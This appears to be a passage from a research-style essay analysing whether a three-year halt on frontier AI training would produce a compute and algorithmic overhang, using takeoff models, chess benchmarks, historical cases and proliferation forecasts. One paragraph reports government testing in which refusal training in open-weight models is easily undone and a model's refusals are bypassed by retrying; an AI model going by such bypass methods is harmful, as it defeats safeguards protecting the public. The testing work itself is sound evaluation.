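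But for most of those seven years, few people were trying to train GPT-2 as cheaply as possible. Progress is much faster when people compete at something similar. In the "nanogpt speedrun", contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight H100s. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a 31-fold speed-up between May 2024 and March 2026, which is more than sixfold a year on unchanged hardware. Later records relied increasingly on newly invented methods rather than borrowed ones, and AI agents contributed four recent records. Methods that help a model this small may do little for a large one. Still, the contest resembles what some researchers would do under a ban on large training runs, and suggests they would make a good deal of progress.

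The price of running a model has fallen even faster than the price of training one. For a fixed level of performance, it has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. These rates are a poor guide to what would happen during a halt. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Because distillation requires a better model to imitate, small models could approach the best existing ones during a halt, but after that the savings from distillation would end.

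### How much compute new ideas need

If inventing better methods took huge amounts of compute, a ban on large runs would hold back algorithms as well as models. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute past innovations had taken. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. For each, he estimated from the original paper how many operations the experiments used and how fast the hardware was.

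Most of the 36 innovations needed surprisingly little compute. The experiments for the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and each model trained on a single machine with eight chips. Nine innovations used almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Barnett also estimated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if each project could use no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about the same number under a cap of eight H100s.

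A cap like that is far stricter than a halt to frontier training, and Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His method could be wrong in either direction. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and later researchers often had to test an idea at much larger scale before anyone trusted it. He also had no data on innovations that companies keep secret. But researchers under a cap would use less compute than the researchers who wrote these papers, who had no reason to save it.

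Some innovations also contribute much more than others, so allowing half of them does not mean allowing half of the progress. The Transformer would have passed under either cap, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain in efficiency to it. But most of that gain appears only in training runs far above the caps, so researchers could have invented the Transformer under a strict cap without finding out how good it was. The two studies are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that a ban on large runs would allow most new ideas while making it harder to tell which of them matter.

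Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute to develop, the number of operations used has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, Barnett expects the typical innovation of 2028 to need about 10²⁴ operations and the typical project to use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow research by then. But 10²⁴ operations is still 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025, so this kind of research could continue under the three-year halt, which stops only frontier runs.

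### Whether a halt would starve its own inputs

The calculations so far assume that chips and algorithms keep improving at roughly their old rates. The main objection to the first premise is that a pause would slow both. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post written in August 2023 and published later, argues that progress depends on hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, and that a pause would reduce demand for nearly all of them. Chip companies would spend less on new designs and factories, investors would put less money into research, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of the steps also have to happen in order, so they might take almost as long after the pause as they would have without it.

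Several commenters disagreed. Nvidia was selling graphics chips for video games long before anyone trained a large language model, and people would keep using existing models during a pause. One commenter thought that existing commitments would sustain spending on chip research for a few years, and that a pause would deter people from joining the field only if it lasted at least five years and they expected it to continue. Another thought that banning only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem. He added that a pause might even attract new companies by giving them time to catch up with the leaders.

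The author replied that Nvidia has to consider demand when it plans. Chip makers' caution about expanding had caused a shortage during a boom, and they would presumably be even more cautious if their largest customers cut back. Those customers also seemed unlikely to raise their budgets every year through a long pause.

One of the commenters estimated the overhang after three years at about 32,000-fold, by multiplying 64 for hardware, 64 for algorithms and 8 for bigger budgets. The hardware figure assumed three new generations of chips, each four times as good for the money. At the rate Epoch AI has measured since, three years of cheaper chips would give 3.3-fold instead of 64-fold. That correction alone lowers the total to about 1,700-fold.

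More recent evidence supports what the commenters said about demand. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to other companies' language models, systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and work on images, biology and robotics. The five also used part of their computing power to run models for customers, which a halt to training would allow. Rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for running models seems to be growing much faster than supply. If frontier training stopped in January 2027, other buyers would probably take most of the chips.

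The evidence on investment favours the objection. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once it does, the companies can keep raising their spending only if they borrow, find new investors or earn much more. All of these are harder if the next generation of models is three years away, even if every existing chip is in use.

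The objection may also get stronger with time, because the larger the share of compute that frontier developers use, the more a halt to their training would cut demand for chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have been acquiring compute faster than the rest of the world. In one illustration, Epoch AI supposes that the two together have 20% of the world's compute and that their compute grows a third faster than the world's. Their share would then double in two and a half years.

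Chips pile up even if investment stops growing. Suppose that sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year through the end of 2026, so that chips sold in 2026 make up about 60% of the world's stock. If spending then stays at its 2026 level during a three-year halt, chips keep getting 49% better per dollar each year, and few wear out, the stock still grows about fivefold. If spending instead drops by 30% for the whole halt, the stock grows about fourfold. Had sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would have grown 15.6-fold. Lower investment could therefore remove much of the expected growth in hardware, but even a fairly severe slump would leave several times as much computing power as before.

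Algorithmic progress is harder to predict. Less money would mean fewer researchers, and without large training runs, those who remained would find it harder to tell which methods work at scale. Yet many of the people who now work on frontier training would move to research that is still legal, and existing AI models could help them, since the speedrun records show that AI agents can already contribute. Progress during a halt could plausibly be slower or faster than threefold a year.

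### Three years from January 2027

At the old rates, the stock of AI chips would grow 2.5-fold a year during the three-year halt, and algorithmic efficiency would grow threefold a year. Effective compute would rise 7.5-fold a year, or about 420-fold by January 2030 (7.5³ ≈ 422). A lower case halves both growth rates on a logarithmic scale by taking the square root of each yearly factor. Chips then grow about 1.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 1.7-fold, so effective compute rises about 20-fold in three years. The lower rate for chips matches the case in which spending falls by 30%, and the lower rate for algorithms is close to the pace at which everything except hardware improved in the GPT-2 example.

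These totals cover everyone's chips, and they matter mainly for the jump. A developer with a fixed budget gains only from lower prices.

| Growth over the three-year halt | All the world's AI chips | A fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware at the old rate | 15.6-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Algorithms at the old rate | 27-fold | 27-fold |
| Effective compute at the old rates | about 420-fold | about 90-fold |
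| Effective compute with both rates halved | about 20-fold | about 9-fold |

The 420-fold figure assumes that the largest training run takes the same share of the world's chips after the halt as before it. Without a halt, that share would probably have grown. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. That is twice as fast as the recent growth in chip sales. Three more years at that pace, with the same progress in algorithms, would have multiplied the effective compute of the largest run by more than 3,000. The largest run after the halt would therefore be smaller than it would have been without one, unless developers also devote a larger share of their chips to training when the halt ends. It is also unclear how quickly they could use the surplus, since they would have to build and debug much larger runs than anyone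 had tried before.

The fixed budget is the better guide to proliferation. A system that costs $1 billion to train in January 2027 would cost about $11 million to match three years later at the old rates, or about $106 million with both rates halved. If better algorithms helped only developers who trained at much larger scale, someone copying the 2027 system would benefit only from cheaper chips and would still pay about $300 million.

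## Estimating the jump when development resumes

A 420-fold rise in effective compute sounds like an enormous jump, but the frontier makes enormous gains in ordinary years too. It helps to ask how long developers would normally need to gain the same factor:

*years of progress waiting = log(accumulated factor) / log(usual yearly factor)*

Because growth compounds, the years of progress in a backlog are proportional to the logarithm of its size. If effective compute usually rises tenfold a year, a hundredfold backlog is two years of progress and a thousandfold backlog is three.

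For the three-year halt that begins in January 2027, the accumulated factor is about 420 if chips and algorithms keep improving at their old rates, and about 20 if both rates halve. The usual yearly factor is harder to choose. The compute behind the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, for a combined factor of 15. But once training runs use as large a share of chips as developers can spare, their compute can grow only as fast as chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, and the yearly factor falls to 7.5.

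| Accumulated by January 2030 | Years of progress waiting, at a usual 15-fold a year | At a usual 7.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 420-fold (old rates) | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 20-fold (both rates halved) | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 90-fold (old rates, fixed budget) | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 9-fold (both rates halved, fixed budget) | 0.8 | 1.1 |

In the first row, developers who could use the whole backlog at once would reach, in January 2030, the level they would otherwise have reached around March 2029. In the best case, they would reach the level they would otherwise have reached in January 2030. Most of the table falls between AI Impacts' two simple models, which assume full catch-up and no catch-up.

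How sudden the jump would feel depends on how quickly developers can use the backlog. If they work through a 2.2-year backlog in six months while ordinary progress continues, AI advances at more than five times the usual pace. If they take three years, it advances at only about 1.7 times the usual pace.

### What slows catch-up

Developers first need the chips in one place, or at least joined by very fast connections. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a post from the 2023 debate about pauses, allows 15 months for building a new supercomputer. This might take less time if the pause covered only frontier training, because most of the chips sold in the meantime would already be running existing models in large data centres. Developers could switch some of those chips to training, but they would have to cut off paying customers.

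The training itself also takes time. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, count months-long training runs among the main brakes on very rapid progress. And few developers would stake everything on a first run 15 times larger than anything they had tried. Suppose they quadruple the size each time instead, and each generation takes six months to train and test. They would then need two generations, or a year, to use up a 15.6-fold backlog of hardware. If the better algorithms went into the same runs, AI would advance by 3.2 years' worth in that one year. (The six months are invented, but the answer is not very sensitive to them. At nine months per generation, the pace is still about two and a half times the usual one.)

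The algorithms may not be ready to use, though, because part of the 27-fold gain would come from promising candidates that nobody had been able to test at large scale. Finding out which ones work takes experiments, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Tom Davidson, who modelled AI takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues more generally in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) that doubling the research talent less than doubles the rate of progress, because people duplicate each other's work and some work can't be done in parallel.

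Expertise may take longer to recover than funding. Heninger expects investors to return soon after a ban ends, but people who have changed careers are harder to bring back, and students will have chosen other fields. Davidson says newcomers can take years to contribute at the cutting edge, especially in chip design. In the three-year halt, researchers would mainly lose experience with very large training runs, where a fault in one of many thousands of machines can ruin weeks of work.

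Data could also hold developers back, since a much larger training run generally needs more or better data. Raw text would keep accumulating, but someone has to select and clean it and write the exercises models practise on. Nobody has a good estimate of how long this would take after a halt.

Safety checks are different because governments can choose how long they take. Heninger's example is recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. The US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to all such experiments in 1974, and a conference at Asilomar the following year replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Regulators have since relaxed some of them, but the rules are still tighter than before the halt. If an AI halt ended the same way, with a required period of testing before each new generation of models, extra chips would not shorten that period.

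### What AI researchers could speed up

AI systems that do AI research would ease some of these limits. The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

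The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Still, a doubling would be a larger acceleration than a catch-up spread over three years, and the acceleration happened without any halt in development.

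Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. He uses a formula in which researchers and the compute for their experiments depend on each other:

*software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute, and some of the speed-up is then due to that compute. After correcting for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

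His formula suggests why progress could jump after a long halt. Ten times as much labour with the same compute makes progress about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55), whereas ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. Thousands of AI copies can supply the labour, but they then run short of compute for experiments. They would have plenty after a halt in which chip production continued.

AI would probably help most with programming, fixing faults and running experiments, which make up much of the engineering skill that people might lose during a halt. It could also produce training data for tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one. It would do much less to speed up the building of chip factories and power stations. It could run safety tests, but people would still have to decide whether to trust an AI's assessment of another AI. Eth and Davidson see possible workarounds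 for both bottlenecks they examine, long training runs and experiments that need a lot of compute, so they think progress could keep accelerating even without additional chips.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also found no strongly diminishing returns. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) But METR was studying a company that was free to train ever larger models. After a three-year halt, the AI researchers available would be models from January 2027 with some later refinements. If capacity for running agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year during the halt, though, developers could run almost a hundred times as many of them as when it began.

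Faster research also changes how the backlog converts into years of progress. If AI has doubled the usual pace, the yearly factor is the square of 15, or 225, and a 420-fold backlog equals only 1.1 years of progress. The gain in capability is the same size as before, but developers would have made it in half the time without the halt. If research on small models speeds up too, the backlog will grow to more than 420-fold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case there is no "usual" yearly factor to use for the conversion, and a halt that began in 2027 would interrupt takeoff.

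### Chess programs on old and new computers

Chess offers a way to measure how far better hardware can substitute for better software, because the programs are easy to rerun and players share a common scale of strength, the Elo rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% against them.

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 special-purpose chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimated how small a computer could have done the same with modern software. The paper limited how many positions Stockfish 8, one of the strongest classical chess programs, could examine, which is roughly equivalent to running it on a slower machine. It simulated 10,000 matches between Stockfish 8 and both slower versions of itself and older programs, then matched each speed to a year when computers that fast were on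 sale.

Stockfish 8 played at Kasparov's level, an Elo rating of 2,850, on the equivalent of a 1994 desktop computer. The largest gap between the old and new programs equalled slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) repeated the test more carefully, using measured speeds of real processors, and found that the program reached that level on a 1997 home computer. Home computers running the software of their own day did not reach it until around 2006. The largest gap was again about ten years.

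This design overhang shows that once machines beat the best human, better software could let far cheaper machines do the same. It doesn't show what happens when hardware improves but software stays the same.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home processor became about eight times as fast over that period. Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points when run with eight times the compute. That is half the gap between the two versions on an independent rating list (379 points), or 30% of the gap that Stockfish's developers measured by playing the versions against each other (631 points). Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13.

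So eight years of faster hardware, with the software frozen, recovered between 30% and 50% of eight years of progress. The figure for AI is similar. If algorithms stood still throughout the three-year halt and chips alone accumulated 15.6-fold, developers would recover about one year of progress at the usual 15-fold a year, or a third of what they had missed. The similarity is partly coincidence, since the two fields have very different growth rates. But both calculations suggest that a hardware overhang alone recovers much less than the whole delay. The chess program also had the easiest possible catch-up, because it needed no retraining and immediately ran faster on a faster machine.

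The 2021 rerun also shows a weakness in measuring a jump by how many times compute multiplies. Cutting the number of positions Stockfish 8 could examine per move to a sixteenth lowered its rating by only 97 points when it started from about 17 million, but by 899 points when it started from 68,000. If AI capabilities flatten in this way, a large backlog of compute would add little to them. But they could still be on the steep part of the curve, where the backlog would add much more. Nobody knows where AGI lies on the curve, and chess has a ceiling on useful skill that research or persuasion may not have.

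### Catch-up growth in other technologies

If pauses generally led to jumps, the same pattern should appear in the history of other technologies. Heninger looked for examples in two collections of historical data, one with 135 entries on costs and production and one with 21 case studies of technical records. He went through several hundred graphs looking for a steady trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery.

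The closest match was the land speed record. It stopped improving in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and made little further progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed the jet engine for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record then rose very quickly for two years, but did not quite return to its old trend before stalling again. Heninger notes that little money was at stake. If fast cars had mattered more, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner, making progress smoother.

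Other graphs looked like an overhang, but the technology itself caused the pause. Optical cables improved steadily, paused and then returned quickly to the trend, because the fourth generation needed three major design changes at once while most generations needed only one. Particle accelerators advanced in similar waves as each design reached its limits and another replaced it. Many of the remaining graphs had no clear trend, or showed a pause followed by growth at the same speed or slower.

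He also looked at Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general kept improving. He could not find comparable costs from before and after, but people drank less afterwards than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. In another case, American nuclear plants were getting rapidly cheaper in the 1960s, until safety rules tightened and costs rose. People who want looser rules hope for prices a tenth of today's. If they believed in overhang, they would extend the 1960s trend to the present and expect prices to fall by a factor of a million.

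Heninger concluded that a jump after an AI pause is possible, but that progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all. He based this partly on politics, since governments seldom lift a ban completely and the coalition that won it usually still exists when it is due to expire. These political obstacles make a jump less likely, but they wouldn't make it smaller if the halt did end on schedule.

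Critics of the comparison can reply that most of these technologies had no equivalent of chips. Progress in fibre optics and particle accelerators depended on research in those fields, so when that research stopped, no major input kept improving. AI developers buy their most important input from other companies, which improve it for many customers, and more of it makes even an unchanged method work better. A fair test would need an interruption that came from outside, an input that kept improving during it, and development that really did resume. The land speed record comes closest to meeting all three conditions, and it did show catch-up growth.

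This weakens Heninger's conclusion considerably but doesn't reverse it. He counted engines, steel and general industrial capacity as inputs, so his collections included many technologies whose inputs improved separately, and he still found only one partial example. Readers of his post suggested the American navy, which built few large warships under the interwar arms treaties while aircraft kept improving, then built carriers very quickly in the 1940s. Heninger found the tonnage figures too unreliable to use, and the world war explains the shipbuilding well enough without any overhang. He was looking for accumulated overhang throughout, but there are very few clean historical tests of it.

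### Why an early AGI could take off faster

OpenAI paired short timelines with slow takeoff, whereas Davidson's model pairs them with fast takeoff. He measures takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point where it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and would take less than a year of adjustment. Most of this period comes before AGI, so it is not takeoff as Bostrom defines it. Davidson's best guess is that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year, unless people choose to go slower.

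Davidson's model first estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all tasks than one that can do a fifth of them. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. The model then estimates how quickly developers can achieve that increase. In his full report for Open Philanthropy, they do so through better software, cheaper computing power and higher spending on the largest training run.

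With human effort alone, crossing the gap takes about eight years. But spending on research rises as AI becomes valuable, and AI takes over a growing part of the research. Together these bring the best guess down to about five years. Davidson also ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges. The median takeoff across these runs lasted 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

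The result depends heavily on how hard AGI is to build. Davidson expressed this as the number of operations it would take to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, and gave his personal odds for two different medians:

| Median compute needed to train AGI | Takeoff under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ operations | about 25% | about 50% | about 80% |
| 10³¹ operations | about 40% | about 70% | about 90% |

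The lower compute requirement brings AGI sooner, and it also makes takeoff faster for two reasons. First, if AGI is fairly easy to reach, the last stretch of progress toward it can't be very long. Second, if AGI is possible early, the largest training run still uses only a small share of the world's chips, so developers can cover much of the remaining distance just by using a larger share. This spending overhang is central to the takeoffs in Davidson's model that last less than a year.

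This contradicts OpenAI if OpenAI means that early AGI tends to come with a slow takeoff. It is weaker evidence on whether delay is dangerous, because Davidson is comparing worlds where AGI is easy to build with worlds where it is hard, and nobody can choose between those. When he holds the difficulty of AGI fixed, the relationship reverses, and a takeoff that is two years shorter goes with AGI arriving three years later. This is because a wide gap means AI becomes useful for research long before it can do everything, which brings AGI forward. Stored compute plays no part in this link between later AGI and faster takeoff.

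If AI can readily automate 20% of tasks in January 2027 and the gap to AGI is 10,000-fold, developers progressing at 15-fold a year cross it in 3.4 years without a halt. Davidson's simplest estimate was eight years because it assumed slower growth, fivefold a year at first and then about 2.5-fold, so recent progress has already cut that estimate by more than half. If a three-year halt leaves a 420-fold backlog, a factor of 24 remains, and AGI arrives 1.2 years after work resumes, provided that developers can use the backlog within that time. With a 20-fold backlog, AGI arrives 2.3 years after work resumes.

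| | Active development from 20% of tasks to AGI | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 3.4 years | mid-2030 |
| Halt, 420-fold backlog | 1.2 years | early 2031 |
| Halt, 20-fold backlog | 2.3 years | spring 2032 |

In the worse case, the halt delays AGI by less than a year and removes almost two-thirds of the time in which people could study steadily improving systems. In the milder case, it delays AGI by nearly two years and removes about a third of that time. This accumulated overhang speeds up takeoff even though the spending overhang that concerned Davidson may be smaller by then. The arithmetic leaves out AI's growing help with research, which would shorten all three periods.

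Davidson's framework leaves out data, ignores delays in putting new systems to work, and assumes that capabilities rise smoothly with effective compute, so it can't represent a sudden breakthrough. Eth and Davidson later examined a takeoff driven by software alone. In such a takeoff, a design overhang would matter more than spare money or stored chips.

### When heavier investment backfires

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses a much simpler model to test whether investing more now makes takeoff gentler. Its author expected it might, but found the opposite.

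The model treats capability as the sum of the logarithms of money invested, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Each can grow only by a fixed amount, which developers gradually use up. An explosive takeoff starts when capability reaches a set threshold, and developers then use up the remaining growth far faster. Developers who rely more on spending to reach the threshold need less improvement in hardware and software to get there. They reach it sooner, but with more software improvement still to find, and software has the most room to grow and can grow fastest.

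The author then tripled the speed at which developers used up the investment pool before takeoff, and the top speed of takeoff rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. The increase was much larger, from 24 to 52, when the model included the copies of the AI that developers can run on their training hardware afterwards, since a bigger machine runs more copies and those copies can do research. As the author says, the absolute numbers mean very little because many of the inputs are arbitrary. The direction is more interesting, and he saw the same trend when he raised investment in Davidson's model.

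Under long timelines, investing earlier did not change the top speed, because spending would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway. Earlier investment would only have given developers more time to study stronger models. So the warning applies to short timelines, where OpenAI hoped that moving fast would help.

The investment pool is a spending overhang and the software pool is close to a design overhang. Neither is stored hardware, so in the model the effect of a pause depends on what is paused. A pause on software research makes takeoff faster, because it leaves more software improvements for the AIs to find. A cap on training runs that lets software research continue could make takeoff slower, as long as the cap lasts until AGI arrives. The three-year halt has features of both. Researchers would use up some of the software pool during the halt, but once it ended, developers could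 again build very large machines and run very many copies of an AI on them.

One commenter thought the model underestimated the benefits of spending quickly. The model assumes a fixed investment pool, but the real pool doubles every couple of years as the world makes more chips, so spending early leaves it less time to grow. This restores some of OpenAI's argument, though the post doesn't estimate how much. The author spent 33 hours on the post and warned that it might be wrong in important ways.

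Another commenter objected to drawing any conclusions from top speeds, because technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only if nobody controls it. With control, takeoff could be orders of magnitude slower than the hardware allows, and the commenter thought a pause might help people secure that control.

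## Counting who could build or run the system

The third premise of the argument against delay is that the number of actors grows before AGI arrives. How many of them are capable depends on whether they have to train a model, modify one or run one, because these tasks cost very different amounts.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model in December 2026. Moonshot, a Beijing company, announced it in October and published its trained parameters, or weights, on 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), it belongs to the 3-trillion-parameter class. Only a well-funded company with many chips and an experienced team could train such a model from scratch.

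Altering a model is far cheaper than building one. Anyone with the weights can train it a little further on their own examples, and a criminal may only need to undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Sometimes they don't need to. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times.

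Running the model requires only enough memory, not training. In compressed form, each parameter takes up about half a byte, so 3 trillion parameters need 1.5 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so 19 chips could barely hold the weights. Three rented machines with eight H100s each would leave some room for the calculations and cost about $72 an hour, at the hourly rate of $24 per machine that people paid to retrain GPT-2. Many people could afford that for an evening, but running the model all year would cost about $630,000.

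People can also use a closed model through its developer's service. They need no chips of their own, but the developer can watch for misuse and cut off their access.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out who gains when training gets cheaper. Their model is

*performance = f(g(investment))*

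where g converts dollars into operations and f converts operations into performance. Better chips raise g and better algorithms raise f, so a dollar buys more performance every year.

Greater compute efficiency has an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the largest developers can build more capable systems than before.

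Suppose a system costs $1 billion to train in January 2027 and the cost of matching it falls by a factor of three each year. This rate is between the fast and slow cases for a fixed budget in the three-year halt. Suppose also that three developers can spend $1 billion on a training run, five can spend $400 million, twelve can spend $120 million, forty can spend $40 million and two hundred can spend $10 million.

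| January | Cost of matching the 2027 system | Actors who can afford it | What $1 billion buys, at 2027 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 billion | 3 | $1 billion |
| 2028 | $333 million | 8 | $3 billion |
| 2029 | $111 million | 20 | $9 billion |
| 2030 | $37 million | 60 | $27 billion |

The third column shows the access effect and the fourth the performance effect. By 2030 sixty actors can build what only three could build before, but the three are now building something much stronger. By January 2032 the cost is about $4 million and the two hundred smallest actors can afford it too. (The budgets are invented, and money alone doesn't train a model.)

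Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to discover most dangerous capabilities first, because these usually appear in the models that take the most compute. The capabilities then spread, but in the meantime the leaders can use their stronger models for defence, for instance to find security flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models.

In practice, leaders have also raised their budgets, which widens their advantage. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leaders have also become more secretive, which slows the access effect. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4, so its later methods spread mainly through leaks, departing staff and researchers elsewhere who have the same ideas.

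A performance ceiling lets smaller actors catch up with the leaders, because further compute adds little once a task is nearly solved. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. A halt to frontier training has much the same effect, because the leaders stop improving while everyone else continues to catch up.

Pilz and colleagues similarly thought a pause by leading developers would probably work only while few actors had the dangerous capability, since more actors would gradually develop it during a long pause. They thought preventing this might take global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and doubted that even these measures could fully control the spread.

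### Comparing the same date or the same system

A halt does not necessarily increase the number of capable actors on a given date. Suppose a more dangerous system would cost $3 billion in January 2027. With the same budgets and the same falling costs, the three leaders could build it in January 2028, eight actors in 2029 and twenty in 2030.

If a worldwide halt lasts until January 2030, nobody builds the system before then. When the halt ends, the system costs $111 million, so twenty actors can afford it immediately. Twenty could also have afforded it then without the halt. The halt removes the two years in which only three, and then eight, actors could have built it.

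The third premise is therefore true in this example if one compares the dates on which the system first becomes available, when twenty actors could afford it instead of three. It is false if one compares the scenarios with and without a halt on the same date. A halt may even reduce the number of actors who could afford the system on a given date, because it probably slows progress in algorithms and chips. If costs fell only ninefold in three years, the system would cost $333 million in January 2030 and only eight actors could afford it.

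The right comparison depends on the danger. OpenAI hoped that AGI's first builders would be few enough to negotiate with each other, which depends on how many there are when AGI first arrives. For the risk that a criminal group obtains a certain system by 2032, the calendar date matters more, and a halt can only reduce that risk or leave it unchanged.

### How many models will be near the frontier

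Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models developers will train above various amounts of compute. They assumed that the world's AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, and that developers would divide it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with different assumptions. These are the medians:

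| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ operations, total so far | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10²⁶ operations, total so far | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Above 10²⁷ operations, total so far | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The number of models above any fixed threshold rises quickly, but the number close to the frontier hardly changes. If AGI arrives late because it is hard to build, and developers keep scaling in the meantime, the forecast gives little reason to expect more builders near the frontier in 2028 than in 2025. If it arrives late because of a halt, others catch up while the frontier stands still, and the number above a fixed threshold is a better guide to how many could build it. OpenAI's worry that the number of builders grows with time therefore fits a halt better than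 long timelines in general.

For 2028, the 90% intervals are 7 to 35 models near the frontier and 45 to 148 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Much of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how concentrated the industry will be. If the largest training run uses half of the compute that goes into released models in a year, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it uses 5%, as many as twenty can. Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and the true counts fell inside the intervals, though sometimes near the edges.

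The forecast counts models, and one developer can release several, so fifteen models near the frontier might come from half as many companies. It also doesn't account for improvements in algorithms, which make a compute threshold a poor measure of danger over several years. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 after training on about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, little more than a quarter as many. Kimi K2.5 is much more capable than GPT-4, but only GPT-4 would be counted in the first three rows of the table.

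### How soon an open copy appears

Training costs matter less if somebody releases the weights publicly, because everyone else can then skip the training. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each major open-weight release, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale.

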